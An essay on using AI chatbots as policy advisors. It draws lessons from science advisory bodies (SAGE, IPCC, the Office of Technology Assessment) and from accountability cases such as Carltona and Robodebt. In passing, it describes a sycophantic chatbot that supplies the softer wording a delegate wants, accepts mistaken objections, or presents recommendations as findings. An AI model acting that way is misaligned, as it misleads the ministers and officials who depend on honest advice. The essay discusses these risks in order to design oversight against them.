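A minister with twenty papers to read that evening may look only at the recommendation and miss how uncertain it is. Some evidence supports this worry. Volunteers who could open the table of IPCC definitions with one click gave ranges for the four main terms that fitted the official ones only 13.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for volunteers who had no table. In one of the trust experiments, doubling or halving the width of a range made little difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Kent conceded that careful wording may be lost on readers who only want the general idea.

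These results are a good argument against long appendices on uncertainty, especially since longer explanations can make readers more confident without good reason, but they don't justify omitting the uncertainty. The British standards recommend putting key judgments first, and a brief can include the most important doubt in the same sentence: "A cap will probably (60–75%) reduce building, unless it exempts new flats." That takes a few seconds to read. The full entry can go underneath for the officials who will question the advice before it reaches the decision-maker.

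Most claims don't need a full account of their uncertainty. If a minister would make the same decision at any probability between 60% and 75%, the AI advisor can say so in the brief and leave out the detail. If her decision would change within that range, the uncertainty belongs in the opening lines. Written probabilities are useful even if the minister never reads them, because officials can check them against outcomes two years later and learn how far to trust the system's next estimate of 75%.

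## What science advisory bodies show about giving advice

A brief can state its uncertainty accurately and still be useless if the opposition assumes that the minister's friends wrote it. For decades, governments have set up expert bodies whose advice they hoped people with opposing interests would accept. Studies of these bodies suggest that their standing depends partly on scientific skill, but also on who chose the members, who may question them, how disagreements are handled and who can read the result.

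### Four roles for an expert

Pielke (2012), in *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, imagines a visitor who asks a local resident where to have dinner. The resident can respond in four ways:

- A **pure scientist** hands over the government's dietary guidelines and takes no interest in the choice.
- A **science arbiter** answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are open.
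- An **issue advocate** argues for one restaurant.
- An **honest broker** sets out the full range of restaurants and leaves the choice to the visitor.

The roles come from combining two views of science with two views of democracy. Poliseli (2026), in *Philosophy of Scientific Advice to Policymakers*, explains the views of science, and a review in American Scientist explains the views of democracy:

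| | Facts come first and can sometimes settle policy | Science for policy involves values and users' needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts compete in politics like any other interest group** | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| **Experts clarify the choices for those who decide** | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke objects to "stealth" advocates, who present their political preferences as findings of science, but not to open advocacy. He also thinks committees make better arbiters and honest brokers than individuals, because every expert has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy.

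A chatbot can play several of these roles in one conversation. If it presents a recommendation as a finding, it misleads the minister much as a stealth advocate would, even if nobody intended it.

### Who draws the line between science and policy

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the expert committees that advise American regulators, Sheila Jasanoff found that advisers and officials negotiate the line between science and policy case by case rather than discovering it. Pielke's roles may therefore be hard to apply, since they are easiest to apply when everyone can see that line. Whether a question is called "scientific" or "policy" also determines whether experts or officials decide it.

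One of her cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ban it as a probable cause of cancer. The agency's scientific panel judged the animal studies too weak to support an estimate of the risk, so the agency dropped the ban and asked for new tests. The quality of the studies was a scientific question, but whether they were good enough to act on also depended on how long people should keep eating treated apples while the agency waited for better studies.

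Jasanoff thinks that committees succeed when they negotiate an account of the evidence that scientists can accept and officials can use. According to Poliseli, Jasanoff has criticised Pielke's scheme as too simple. The scheme is still a useful checklist for an adviser who wants to be open about what she is doing, but applying it requires some of the judgments that Jasanoff describes.

When an official asks a chatbot whether the evidence justifies a ban, officials and scientists may never discuss how strong the evidence needs to be. The developer's training and the wording of the request determine that threshold, and the official may not notice that there was a choice to make. A department could restore some of the discussion by having the tool report each study's weaknesses, then asking officials and scientists to decide together whether the studies are good enough to act on.

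### SAGE during the pandemic

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives ministers a single source of scientific advice in a crisis. Its work on Covid-19 is unusually well documented because a public inquiry examined it. The inquiry's report on political decisions, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), records 105 SAGE meetings between January 2020 and February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists.

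SAGE has no permanent members. Its chairs, the chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and the chief medical officer Chris Whitty, picked experts to suit the current questions. This let them assemble a group quickly, but Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint people who were already known. Modellers from two London institutions dominated the modelling subgroup. Leon Danon, a member from Bristol, thought a broader group would have given sounder advice.

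After each meeting, officials wrote minutes that set out a consensus. One of the modellers estimated that reaching consensus took at most two extra days. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice, arguing that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which one to listen to and then rely on one person's view. But officials left minority opinions out of the minutes and only occasionally recorded how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling subgroup, objected that giving ministers a single view steers them towards a single policy. Hallett judges that the consensus approach worked on balance, but recommends that future minutes state the group's confidence and explain the main uncertainties.

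The chairs also kept the scientists away from politics by not telling them what ministers were discussing. This protected the advice from pressure, but politics still influenced the evidence because the scientists had to guess what ministers would find useful or acceptable. John Edmunds, another modeller, said the subgroup was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because he didn't know whether such measures were politically acceptable.

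SAGE's remit did not include the economy, and the government set up no equivalent body for economic advice. The Treasury did not estimate how jobs or output would be affected with or without a lockdown. It argued that nobody could model this reliably. That may be true, but it left ministers to decide with extensive modelling of infections and very little of the economic damage.

At first the government kept SAGE's membership, papers and minutes secret. Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, but outsiders could not check what the science was. A former chief scientific adviser set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which gave its advice in public. On 20 March the government released a first set of papers, on 4 May the names of members who agreed to be named, and on 29 May the minutes of all the meetings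 up to then.

Publication allowed other scientists to criticise the advice, but the former head of the office that runs SAGE told the Covid inquiry that it also led to more abuse of scientists (openDemocracy, *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*). Hallett recommends publishing scientific, economic and social advice early in future emergencies, with exceptions for matters such as personal safety. The UK Government (2026) replied that it would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but that the government of the day would weigh the risks of sharing technical advice, which leaves the decision with the ministers whom the advice might embarrass.

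### The IPCC and its line-by-line approval

The IPCC has 195 member governments, many with opposing interests in fossil fuels. Governments and observer organisations nominate its authors, and a bureau of elected scientists selects them. For its current assessment, the IPCC chose 664 experts from 3,771 nominees and checked them for conflicts of interest. Just over half of those chosen come from developing countries or countries in economic transition.

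The IPCC (2013) rules set out what happens to a report:

1. Outside experts review the first draft.
2. Governments and experts review a second draft.
3. The authors revise it again, in consultation with two to four review editors for each chapter.
4. Government delegates approve a short summary for policymakers line by line, in consultation with the authors.
5. They accept the full report as a whole, without debating each line.

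The panel then publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Authors must identify competing views that have significant scientific support. The IPCC (2024) also requires review editors to ensure that an annex describes any remaining significant scientific differences.

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss the summary later, because its delegates agreed to every sentence. The IPCC (2024) says in a fact sheet that government endorsement underpins a report's authority. The authors' presence limits what delegates can change. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the approval sessions, describes the authors as judges of whether proposed wording fits the underlying report.

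The authors can't protect everything, however, and the same study found that sentences can become vaguer or disappear. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters or fuel producers weakened the 2023 summary. Pielke instead accuses the panel of stealth advocacy, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* Governments may therefore weaken a summary that critics already consider too political.

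Membership is also less balanced at the most influential stage, drafting the summaries. *The Politics of Approval* reports that 14 countries supplied 60% of the summary authors in the last two assessments, and that the United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied about a third.

The process is also slow. The current assessment began in July 2023 and should end in late 2029. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that delegates meeting in Lima in October 2025 could not reach a compromise on the workplan. This pace may suit a problem that develops over decades, but it is too slow for a minister who needs advice within days.

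### An office that served both parties

An advisory body for a legislature has to serve parties that are trying to defeat each other. The US Congress created one, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. Its board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Congressional committees requested studies, and panels of experts and interested groups commented on the drafts. The office produced about 750 reports, which usually set out options without recommending one, much as Pielke's honest broker would.

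Even so, the office could not avoid Jasanoff's problem. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for it on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was so unlikely that national policy should not be based on it. This conclusion combined a judgment about physics and engineering with one about policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office stood by it.

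The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that the Office of Technology Assessment became neutral to survive, because it depended on both parties. Neutrality earned it respect but few determined defenders, since neither party gained much from it. Its studies also took a year or more, so some arrived too late for the vote they concerned. In 1995, a new Republican majority that wanted to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year. Its balanced board had given both parties a say in its work but couldn't protect its budget. After the office closed, Congress could still read its reports but had lost the staff who could explain them or apply them to a new bill.

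### Why honest advisers are not enough

Kurtulmuş argues in *Science-Based Policymaking* that even scientists who share the public's values can produce advice that doesn't reflect those values. Scientists have to decide how cautious to be when evidence is incomplete, and their choices interact when someone combines their results.

Suppose that a coastal city is considering better sea defences, and its citizens want moderate caution. Climate scientists think there is a 15% chance of a damaging rise in sea level. To be cautious, they raise their estimate by a fifth and report 18%. Economists think the damage would be $125 million, and they also add a fifth, reporting $150 million. The city multiplies the two figures to get the average loss it should expect:

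best estimates: 0.15 × $125 million = $18.75 million

reported figures: 0.18 × $150 million = $27 million

The result is 44% too high, although each group added only 20%. If the defences cost $22 million and would prevent all the damage, the city would build them if it used the reported figures, but not if it used the best estimates. Neither group could have prevented this error alone, because neither knew what the other had added.

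A one-sided study can also form part of a balanced body of evidence. An influential Imperial College model of March 2020 left out the effects of lockdowns on the economy, schooling and mental health. Kurtulmuş points out that this omission matters much less if ministers also have good studies of those effects. British ministers had little economic modelling to consider alongside the model.

The philosopher Stephen John suggests treating each discipline like a banker or a doctor, who advises you as if only money or health mattered, and leaving the minister to combine their advice. Kurtulmuş replies that this doesn't help the coastal city. The economists' damage estimate is of little use until someone multiplies it by the climate scientists' probability, and knowing what each discipline generally cares about won't reveal the hidden fifths.

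Advisers and governments may also want to shape the evidence. In another of Kurtulmuş's examples, a city asks whether parks or bike lanes would do more for public health. The health benefits are about equal, but parks do more for the economy and bike lanes more for the environment. Advisers who prefer bike lanes can mention the environmental benefits and omit the economic ones without saying anything false. A government can get a similar result by choosing sympathetic experts or never asking about the economy.

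Kurtulmuş therefore looks for safeguards in institutions instead of relying on individual honesty, but each safeguard has a drawback. Limiting advisers to the questions they are asked makes it harder for them to steer the government but easier for the government to steer the evidence. Fixed rules about which costs every study must cover would restrain both advisers and the government, but nobody can list all the relevant costs in advance. Opposition parties could help choose and question the experts, though they might use this power to embarrass the government. Two rival bodies would expose each other's errors but leave the public unsure which to believe. Kurtulmuş prefers one body whose members publish reasoned dissents, as judges of the US Supreme Court do.

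An AI advisor often combines evidence from different fields. It could catch the double caution in the sea-defence figures if both reports disclosed their adjustments. But it could also make the problem worse by adding another fifth of its own, which would raise the expected loss to $32.4 million, slightly above the highest figure that the original evidence supports.

### What could do the same work for an AI advisor

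*AI tools as science policy advisers?*, a 2023 comment in *Nature* by Allegra, Tyler and colleagues, proposed using LLMs to sift and summarise evidence for policymakers. They thought the tools could be excellent at this, but only with safeguards and human involvement. British officials have since tried such tools, including in the trial where two reviews of the same question shared only four studies. Bandola-Gill's *The End of Advisors?* draws on interviews with experts and decision-makers in British science advice to examine how the tools change their roles. She notes that most research has focused on AI's promise and risks instead of everyday practice. There is therefore little direct evidence on which features of an advisory body an AI system needs, so the comparison between advisory bodies and AI rests mainly on what each feature does for human advisers.

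An AI advisor's remit is easy to write down but harder to enforce. SAGE's scientists often received questions that were too vague or too detailed for the evidence, and had to ask officials to rephrase them. This caused delays, but it meant someone noticed the bad questions. A chatbot will usually answer such a question at once. Its instructions could require it to restate the question, name the parts outside its tested competence and say which costs it has not considered. Testers could then send it 100 unsuitable questions and count how many it answers anyway.

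**Independence** depends on who controls a chatbot's standing instructions. A government can influence advice by choosing its own experts, but it has to find willing people. If it writes the chatbot's instructions, it can change them in a minute without telling anyone. A national statistics office or a parliamentary research service could control the instructions instead and publish a dated record of every change. Replacing the authors at an IPCC session would be harder, because they can tell a delegate that the report doesn't support his wording, while a sycophantic chatbot may supply the softer sentence. Software could compare each edited sentence with its source and flag a mismatch, but a person would still have to insist on the correction.

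**Balanced membership** has no close equivalent inside a model. Chatbots from rival developers can share errors, so consulting several adds less variety than it seems to. It is better to balance the people who choose the documents, write the instructions and set the tests. A parliament could copy the American office by putting its AI tool under the control of a board with equal numbers from government and opposition. Each party could submit questions on which it expects bias, and the board could publish the tool's answers. This would still leave out some people whose knowledge matters. Hallett criticises Scotland's Covid advisory group for having no direct representation of vulnerable people. A chatbot can list concerns that disabled people might have, but those people have had no chance to correct the list.

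**Peer review** can't cover everything an AI advisor writes. The IPCC's reviewers spend weeks on each draft, while civil servants were sending Redbox about 30,000 messages a week in 2025. A department could have outside experts review the system before adoption, a random sample of its answers every month, and every brief behind a major decision. The reviewers' comments should go to a named official as well as to the chatbot. IPCC authors have to defend or change their text when a reviewer objects, but a chatbot may accept a mistaken objection as readily as a correct one.

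A chatbot can imitate recorded dissent by writing a minority report on any subject in seconds, but it would do so whatever the evidence, so a minister learns nothing from the report's existence. When Woolhouse disagreed with a consensus, ministers could have learned that an informed person, after hearing the arguments, still thought the majority was wrong. An AI brief can approach this by reporting where separately tested systems disagreed and which study best supports the other side. On large decisions, it should also include signed objections from human experts who have read it. Van-Tam's worry that a minister may just pick the opinion she likes applies here too, so each objector should state what evidence would settle the matter.

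AI could improve publication more than any other feature of advisory bodies. A model has no family who could be threatened over its advice, so a government has one less reason to keep that advice secret. Software can also save the request, sources and answer as they are produced, so a secretariat doesn't have to write up minutes weeks later. The officials who configure the system and check its output could still be threatened. Kurtulmuş argues that governments could keep advisers' names confidential if the opposition had a say in choosing them, because the public would then have less reason to suspect a hand-picked panel. A parliament could apply the same rule to the staff behind an AI advisor and publish everything the system wrote.

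## Who answers for a decision that AI advice shaped

If a government publishes what its AI system wrote, outsiders can find the mistakes, but someone still has to explain how a mistake became policy. In a 2007 article, Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a minister answers to parliament, a department to a court, and an official to her manager.

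Only some parts of this relationship survive when the advice comes from a chatbot:

| Element | Human adviser | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person with a post and duties | Software, which has no duty to anyone |
| Explanation | She can say what she read and why she believed it | It can produce an explanation, which may not match how it reached the answer |
| Questions and judgment | A committee can question her and criticise her work | A committee can test the system and criticise its output |
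| Consequences | She may lose her post or her reputation | It has nothing to lose, though the government can stop using it |

Questioning is the part of accountability that works best with an AI advisor. A parliamentary committee could send a chatbot a hundred versions of a question, which no human witness would tolerate. But the supplier may have replaced the version that wrote the advice, so the answers might not show how that version behaved. The chatbot also can't accept blame or fear it. A person therefore has to answer for the decision instead, and it is often hard to say which person.

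### One brief and three kinds of failure

Suppose a junior official must write a brief on a proposed rent cap by five o'clock. She asks the department's chatbot for a draft, corrects two figures and sends it to her manager, who shortens it. The brief says that rent caps have had little effect on the supply of homes. It omits a foreign study of landlords who turned their flats into holiday lets, because the department's digital team had limited the chatbot's searches to British sources. The minister introduces the cap, and within two years a tenth of the city's rented flats are holiday lets.

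The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". We can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it, and sometimes neither the maker nor the user can. This describes part of what happened. Nobody at the supplier could have known that the model would write that paragraph, and the official had never heard of the missing study. But the paragraph did no harm until people relied on it. They knew that chatbots leave things out, and they could have looked for contrary evidence or delayed the decision. The gap is much wider when a machine's output takes effect without anyone adopting it.

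In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. In the example, the official assumed that her manager would notice any gaps, and the manager assumed that she had searched properly. The digital team knew about the search limit but not about rents, while the minister trusted all of them. AI involves more people, including the supplier's staff and whoever wrote the chatbot's instructions. Thompson wanted to ask what each person did, what they knew and whether they could have acted differently, rather than blame the person at the top for everything or blame only the organisation. On this view, the digital team should answer for not telling users about the limit, and the manager for not asking what the search had covered.

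An inquiry might blame a junior official for failing to check the AI's output. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what went wrong. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which attention centred more on the pilots' errors than on how the automation had left them unprepared.

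Naming one person in advance can cause the third failure, even though it may seem to fix the first two. Before accepting that the junior official was at fault, an inquiry should ask whether she could have found the study by five o'clock with the tools she had.

### Ministers, officials and the Carltona principle

British law holds the minister responsible for the rent cap. By convention, ministers answer to parliament for what their departments do. The courts built on this convention in 1943, when Carltona, a food manufacturer, challenged the wartime requisition of its factory. An official had signed the order, and the company complained that the minister had never considered the matter personally. The Court of Appeal said that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person. It held that an official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and that the minister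 must answer for it in parliament.

Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions* that, under the Carltona principle, an official acts as the minister's "alter ego" rather than exercising a delegated power. In her annual lecture on 10 November 2026, the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, said the principle means that "there is no distinction between the decisions of officials and Ministers". *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (Romeo, 2026) calls it the core principle under which the civil service operates.

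The Carltona principle, which lets officials act in a minister's name, has limits. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the 1970s convictions of the Irish republican Gerry Adams for trying to escape from detention. A junior minister had signed the order detaining him, and the court held that the law required the secretary of state to consider the case personally. Daly's *Escape from Carltona?* discusses how far the importance of the interests at stake should affect such rulings, which earlier judges disagreed about.

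A chatbot is not an official, so its output does not count as the minister's decision under the Carltona principle. When an official adopts a chatbot's draft, however, it becomes her work, and the minister answers for it as for any other brief. If software made the decision and no official adopted it, a court could treat that as delegation and ask whether parliament had allowed it.

In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that, under Carltona, a minister is treated as knowing everything her officials know. She need not read every document, but she must know enough to take account of whatever the law requires her to consider. An AI summary that omits such a matter could therefore make her decision unlawful, even if her department had the missing fact on file.

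These rules settle who must answer, which partly solves the problem of many hands. They help less with finding out who made the mistake. Yong (2026) argues in *Bureaucracy and Distrust* that lawyers think about the civil service mainly in terms of ministerial responsibility, and that this makes supporting ministers an official's primary duty. Officials who appear before a parliamentary committee normally speak on the minister's behalf. A committee investigating the rent cap might question the minister for two hours without hearing from the team that restricted the search.

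Romeo is leading a review of the civil service that could address who answers for decisions shaped by AI advice. It covers accountabilities and reporting lines, the statutory basis of the service, and AI as a means of improving delivery (Dunton, 2026, *Cabinet Office sets out terms of reference for civil service review*). The terms list AI and accountability separately, but the review should consider them together. For example, it could decide whether the person who configures a department's chatbot must give evidence about it. The review's report is due before summer 2027.

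### The American duty to give reasons

English law imposes no general duty on ministers to give reasons for their decisions. In the United States, by contrast, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and explain the basis and purpose of the final version. A court can strike down a rule that it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious".

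The leading case began in 1981, when the transport regulator cancelled a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts because it had come to doubt that the automatic belts would save many lives. The Supreme Court ruled against the regulator two years later because, even if it was right about the belts, it had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. An agency must look at the relevant data and explain how the data led to its choice. Courts also generally judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by better ones its lawyers think of later.

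The same department is now a test case for how this duty applies to AI. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. According to the report, the department's general counsel told staff that it didn't need perfect rules, only "good enough" ones.

Requiring an agency to give reasons for a rule used to force someone there to think, because it is hard to write forty pages of justification otherwise. An LLM can write the forty pages for whatever rule its user has already chosen. A judge may not be able to tell whether an official did the reasoning, since American courts rarely question officials about how they reached a decision. An AI-written explanation that covers the data and the alternatives could therefore survive a legal challenge even if no official ever reasoned that way.

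The duty still has value, because it gives opponents an explanation to challenge. A carmaker or a safety group can look up every study that the explanation cites, and the agency must respond to significant comments. This check fails if the agency also uses an LLM to summarise the comments and write the replies without reading the important ones. An agency could protect the check by requiring the official who signs a rule to explain its main choices to colleagues without notes. In the 1983 case, colleagues could have exposed the gap in the agency's reasoning just by asking why it had not required airbags.

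### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an unlawful policy can continue for years even when people in government already have the advice that should stop it. The scheme used no LLM, and it made demands on individuals, but the failure of accountability was among the officials and ministers who ran it.

Welfare payments in Australia depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme took annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits. Her average was A$500 a fortnight, so it looked as though she had hidden that amount every fortnight she was on benefits. If she couldn't produce old payslips to prove otherwise, the government could demand repayment.

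In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the social services department advised that averaging in this way did not fit the law. A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, in early 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet a few weeks later said that it wouldn't. The Royal Commission into the scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

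Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. In 2017 a member of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish such rulings, so the public didn't learn of them. The commission found that officials misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating complaints. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the department a draft opinion that the practice was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, as it was about to lose a court case. By then it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021.

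The commission's 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." A later inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had already left.

Matthias's gap doesn't explain this case, because anyone could understand the calculation and officials knew about the legal problem from the start. Thompson's problem fits much better, since two departments, their lawyers and a succession of ministers could each treat legality as someone else's concern. Yong's argument about Britain may also help explain it, because Australia has a similar system. Officials whose main duty is to support ministers have a reason not to press unwelcome advice.

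The government already had early warnings, and AI could have added another. But AI could also make unwelcome advice easier to hide. The law firm's draft stayed in the files, where the commission found it five years later, but an official who dislikes a chatbot's answer to a legal question can reword the question until she gets a different answer, then file only that. A department that uses AI for such questions should therefore save every answer automatically, including those that nobody used.

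### What outsiders can find out

Freedom of information laws let people ask public bodies for the documents they hold. In Britain, *New Scientist* used one to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. AlgorithmWatch reports that there were only seven. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The question about small businesses comes closest to a request for policy advice, but the prompts alone don't show whether the reply influenced anything he did.

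The release established that a minister's conversations with a chatbot can be public records. When people later asked for wider sets of prompts, the government rejected their requests as "vexatious". British law allows this on several grounds, including that a request would impose an unreasonable burden. Some of the requests may well have been too broad, since a department with thousands of users could hold millions of prompts. Departments should file the AI conversations behind each major decision with the other papers on it. A journalist could then ask for one file, and officials would find it much harder to call the request a burden.

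AlgorithmWatch tried a similar approach in Germany, asking for the prompts that the chancellor, the digital minister and the research minister had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry's denial contradicted its minister's account of using Claude for an hour or two a day. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellery missed its deadline. Both replies could be literally true if ministers regard a chatbot on their own phones as private. Governments have already had this argument about WhatsApp, and the sensible rule for both is that a conversation that helps a minister decide something belongs in the public record, whatever device it took place on.

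Governments also publish information unprompted. Britain's algorithmic transparency records describe tools that public bodies use, such as Redbox and the Treasury's document retrieval system, HERMeS. AlgorithmWatch found these records useful for learning which tools exist, but they give only a limited picture of how a tool influences decisions. The Redbox record, for example, doesn't show whether Redbox wrote a paragraph of the brief on disability benefits. Germany also has a public register of government AI. When members of the Left party asked about AI in the federal government in October 2025, ministers largely referred them to material already published.

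Disclosure laws cannot reveal AI use that nobody recorded. AlgorithmWatch cites research describing undocumented use of generative AI as already widespread in public administration.

### An owner, a record and a second reader

Much official guidance tells staff to keep a human in charge without explaining what that person should do. The UK Government's AI Playbook, for instance, calls for "meaningful human control at the right stages." Swiss guidance goes further by requiring officials to be able to justify, at any time, a decision based on a generative AI tool's results. AlgorithmWatch welcomes this requirement but asks how officials are supposed to meet it.

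Its own guidelines propose a procedure, which Helming and Marsh would apply whenever a chatbot could affect the aims of a piece of work, the interests it considers, the options it offers or the reasons it gives. Copying figures from documents into a table would usually be exempt. The team names one owner, who does the work and can defend how the chatbot influenced it. The owner keeps a short record of what the chatbot supplied and which parts of the work it affected. The owner also records which suggestions the team adopted, which it distrusted or merely followed up, and whether the team tried framing the issue differently.

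A second person checks the record before the work goes further, and sends the work back if the record contains no evidence that anyone challenged the chatbot's answers.

For the brief on rents, an honest record would have read: "The chatbot summarised the evidence. We accepted the summary and corrected two figures. We did no other search." It would have taken a minute to write, and any careful reader would have seen that nobody had looked for contrary evidence. In the guidelines' traffic example, the team has more to record because it asks for each option's weaknesses as well as its strengths and sends the most important figures to analysts. The manager who checks the record still thinks the chatbot had too much influence on the first shortlist, which she could not have noticed from the finished brief.

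The checker in that example is also the owner's manager. Helming and Marsh allow the checker to be either a more senior colleague or a specialist in AI accountability. A manager knows the subject, but she may have set the deadline and want the brief delivered on time. For a major decision, someone outside the team should check the record, as an auditor would.

In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) propose five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. They say a specific person should answer for each decision an LLM contributes to. They add that this accountability is real only if people already control how they use the model and verify what it produces.

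Fourie and colleagues point out that failing to disclose the use of an LLM isn't plagiarism, because it doesn't involve taking another author's work. They base the duty to disclose on legitimacy instead, since people need to understand how a policy came about. Disclosure should therefore increase as the model's role moves from improving the language to supplying the substance. This is more useful than putting the same label on everything, but the boundary between language and substance can be unclear. An official who asks only for a plainer sentence may get one that changes "a small risk" to "no risk".

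Their own paper shows the value and limits of disclosure. It discloses that an LLM helped collect and synthesise sources, wrote the first draft of the summary table and assisted with the final editing, while the authors verified the facts and take responsibility. Readers learn where to be careful, but they can't tell which sources the model found or what the authors rejected, so a government that published a similar note would still need the fuller record.

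Suppliers have duties too, though an official can't enforce them alone. Fourie and colleagues warn that AI tools are often switched on by default, under terms that can change without notice. They want governments to choose the model, data and infrastructure deliberately and remain able to do the work without the model. A contract could support this by requiring the supplier to give notice before replacing a model, keep the old version available for investigations and report serious faults. It could also provide for refunds, like the one Deloitte paid for its faulty report in Australia. A refund penalises the company, but it doesn't replace a minister's explanation to parliament of why they relied on the report.

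These procedures still need testing in real departments. AlgorithmWatch itself asks whether documentation changes what people do or just creates paperwork. A department could find out by reading fifty records and counting how often the owner's checks changed the advice. If they never did, people are probably filling in the form after they have finished the work.

### When the owner is only someone to blame

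The junior official in the example had a few hours, no training in housing economics and a chatbot with a hidden search limit. Naming her as the brief's owner would have given the inquiry someone to blame without improving the brief. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, makes a related objection to rules that keep a human "in the loop", because that human often only reviews the outputs at the end, after other people have chosen the objectives and constraints that shaped them. Experiments on human review suggest that even a conscientious owner will miss many errors.

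Helming and Marsh list rubber-stamping and lack of expertise among the risks of their procedure and make leaders responsible for reducing them. They also want managers to allow time for the checks when they plan work, even under pressure. But departments under pressure are the ones that will skip this step, so the owner needs some protection when they do.

The brief's owner could begin by stating what she has checked. Suppose the brief contains 40 factual claims and each takes six minutes to verify. Checking them all would take four hours, so if she has one hour, she can check ten, and the brief should say which ten. The minister then knows that 30 claims are unverified. Whoever insisted on the deadline answers for that risk, and the owner answers only for the ten claims she checked and for choosing them sensibly.

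The owner of a brief also needs the right to refuse. The British government already gives one to the senior officials who are personally responsible to parliament for their departments' spending. If such an official considers a minister's spending plan improper, unworkable or poor value, the official can ask for a written direction. The minister can still go ahead, but the direction normally becomes public and makes clear that the minister is responsible. A department could use a simpler version for AI-assisted briefs. An owner who thinks a brief isn't ready would write down why, and anyone who sends it on regardless would add their own name. If Australia's lawyers had been able to demand such a signature in 2015, someone would have had to sign a statement that Robodebt could go ahead without new legislation.

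Junior officials may still be afraid to use this right against the people who decide their promotions. An auditor could look for departments where nobody refuses, since thousands of briefs without an objection would be a bad sign. Lack of expertise is a harder problem, because a newcomer can't learn housing economics in an extra hour. If nobody in the department can judge the chatbot's main claims, the department should find an outside expert or tell the minister that it could not check them.

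Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argued in a lecture on automated government that no single mechanism is enough to put public law values into practice. The brief on rents needed several mechanisms. A notice about the search limit would have warned the official, a second reader could have asked about foreign evidence, and a saved record would have let parliament find out what happened. The minister would still have had to explain why she chose the cap.
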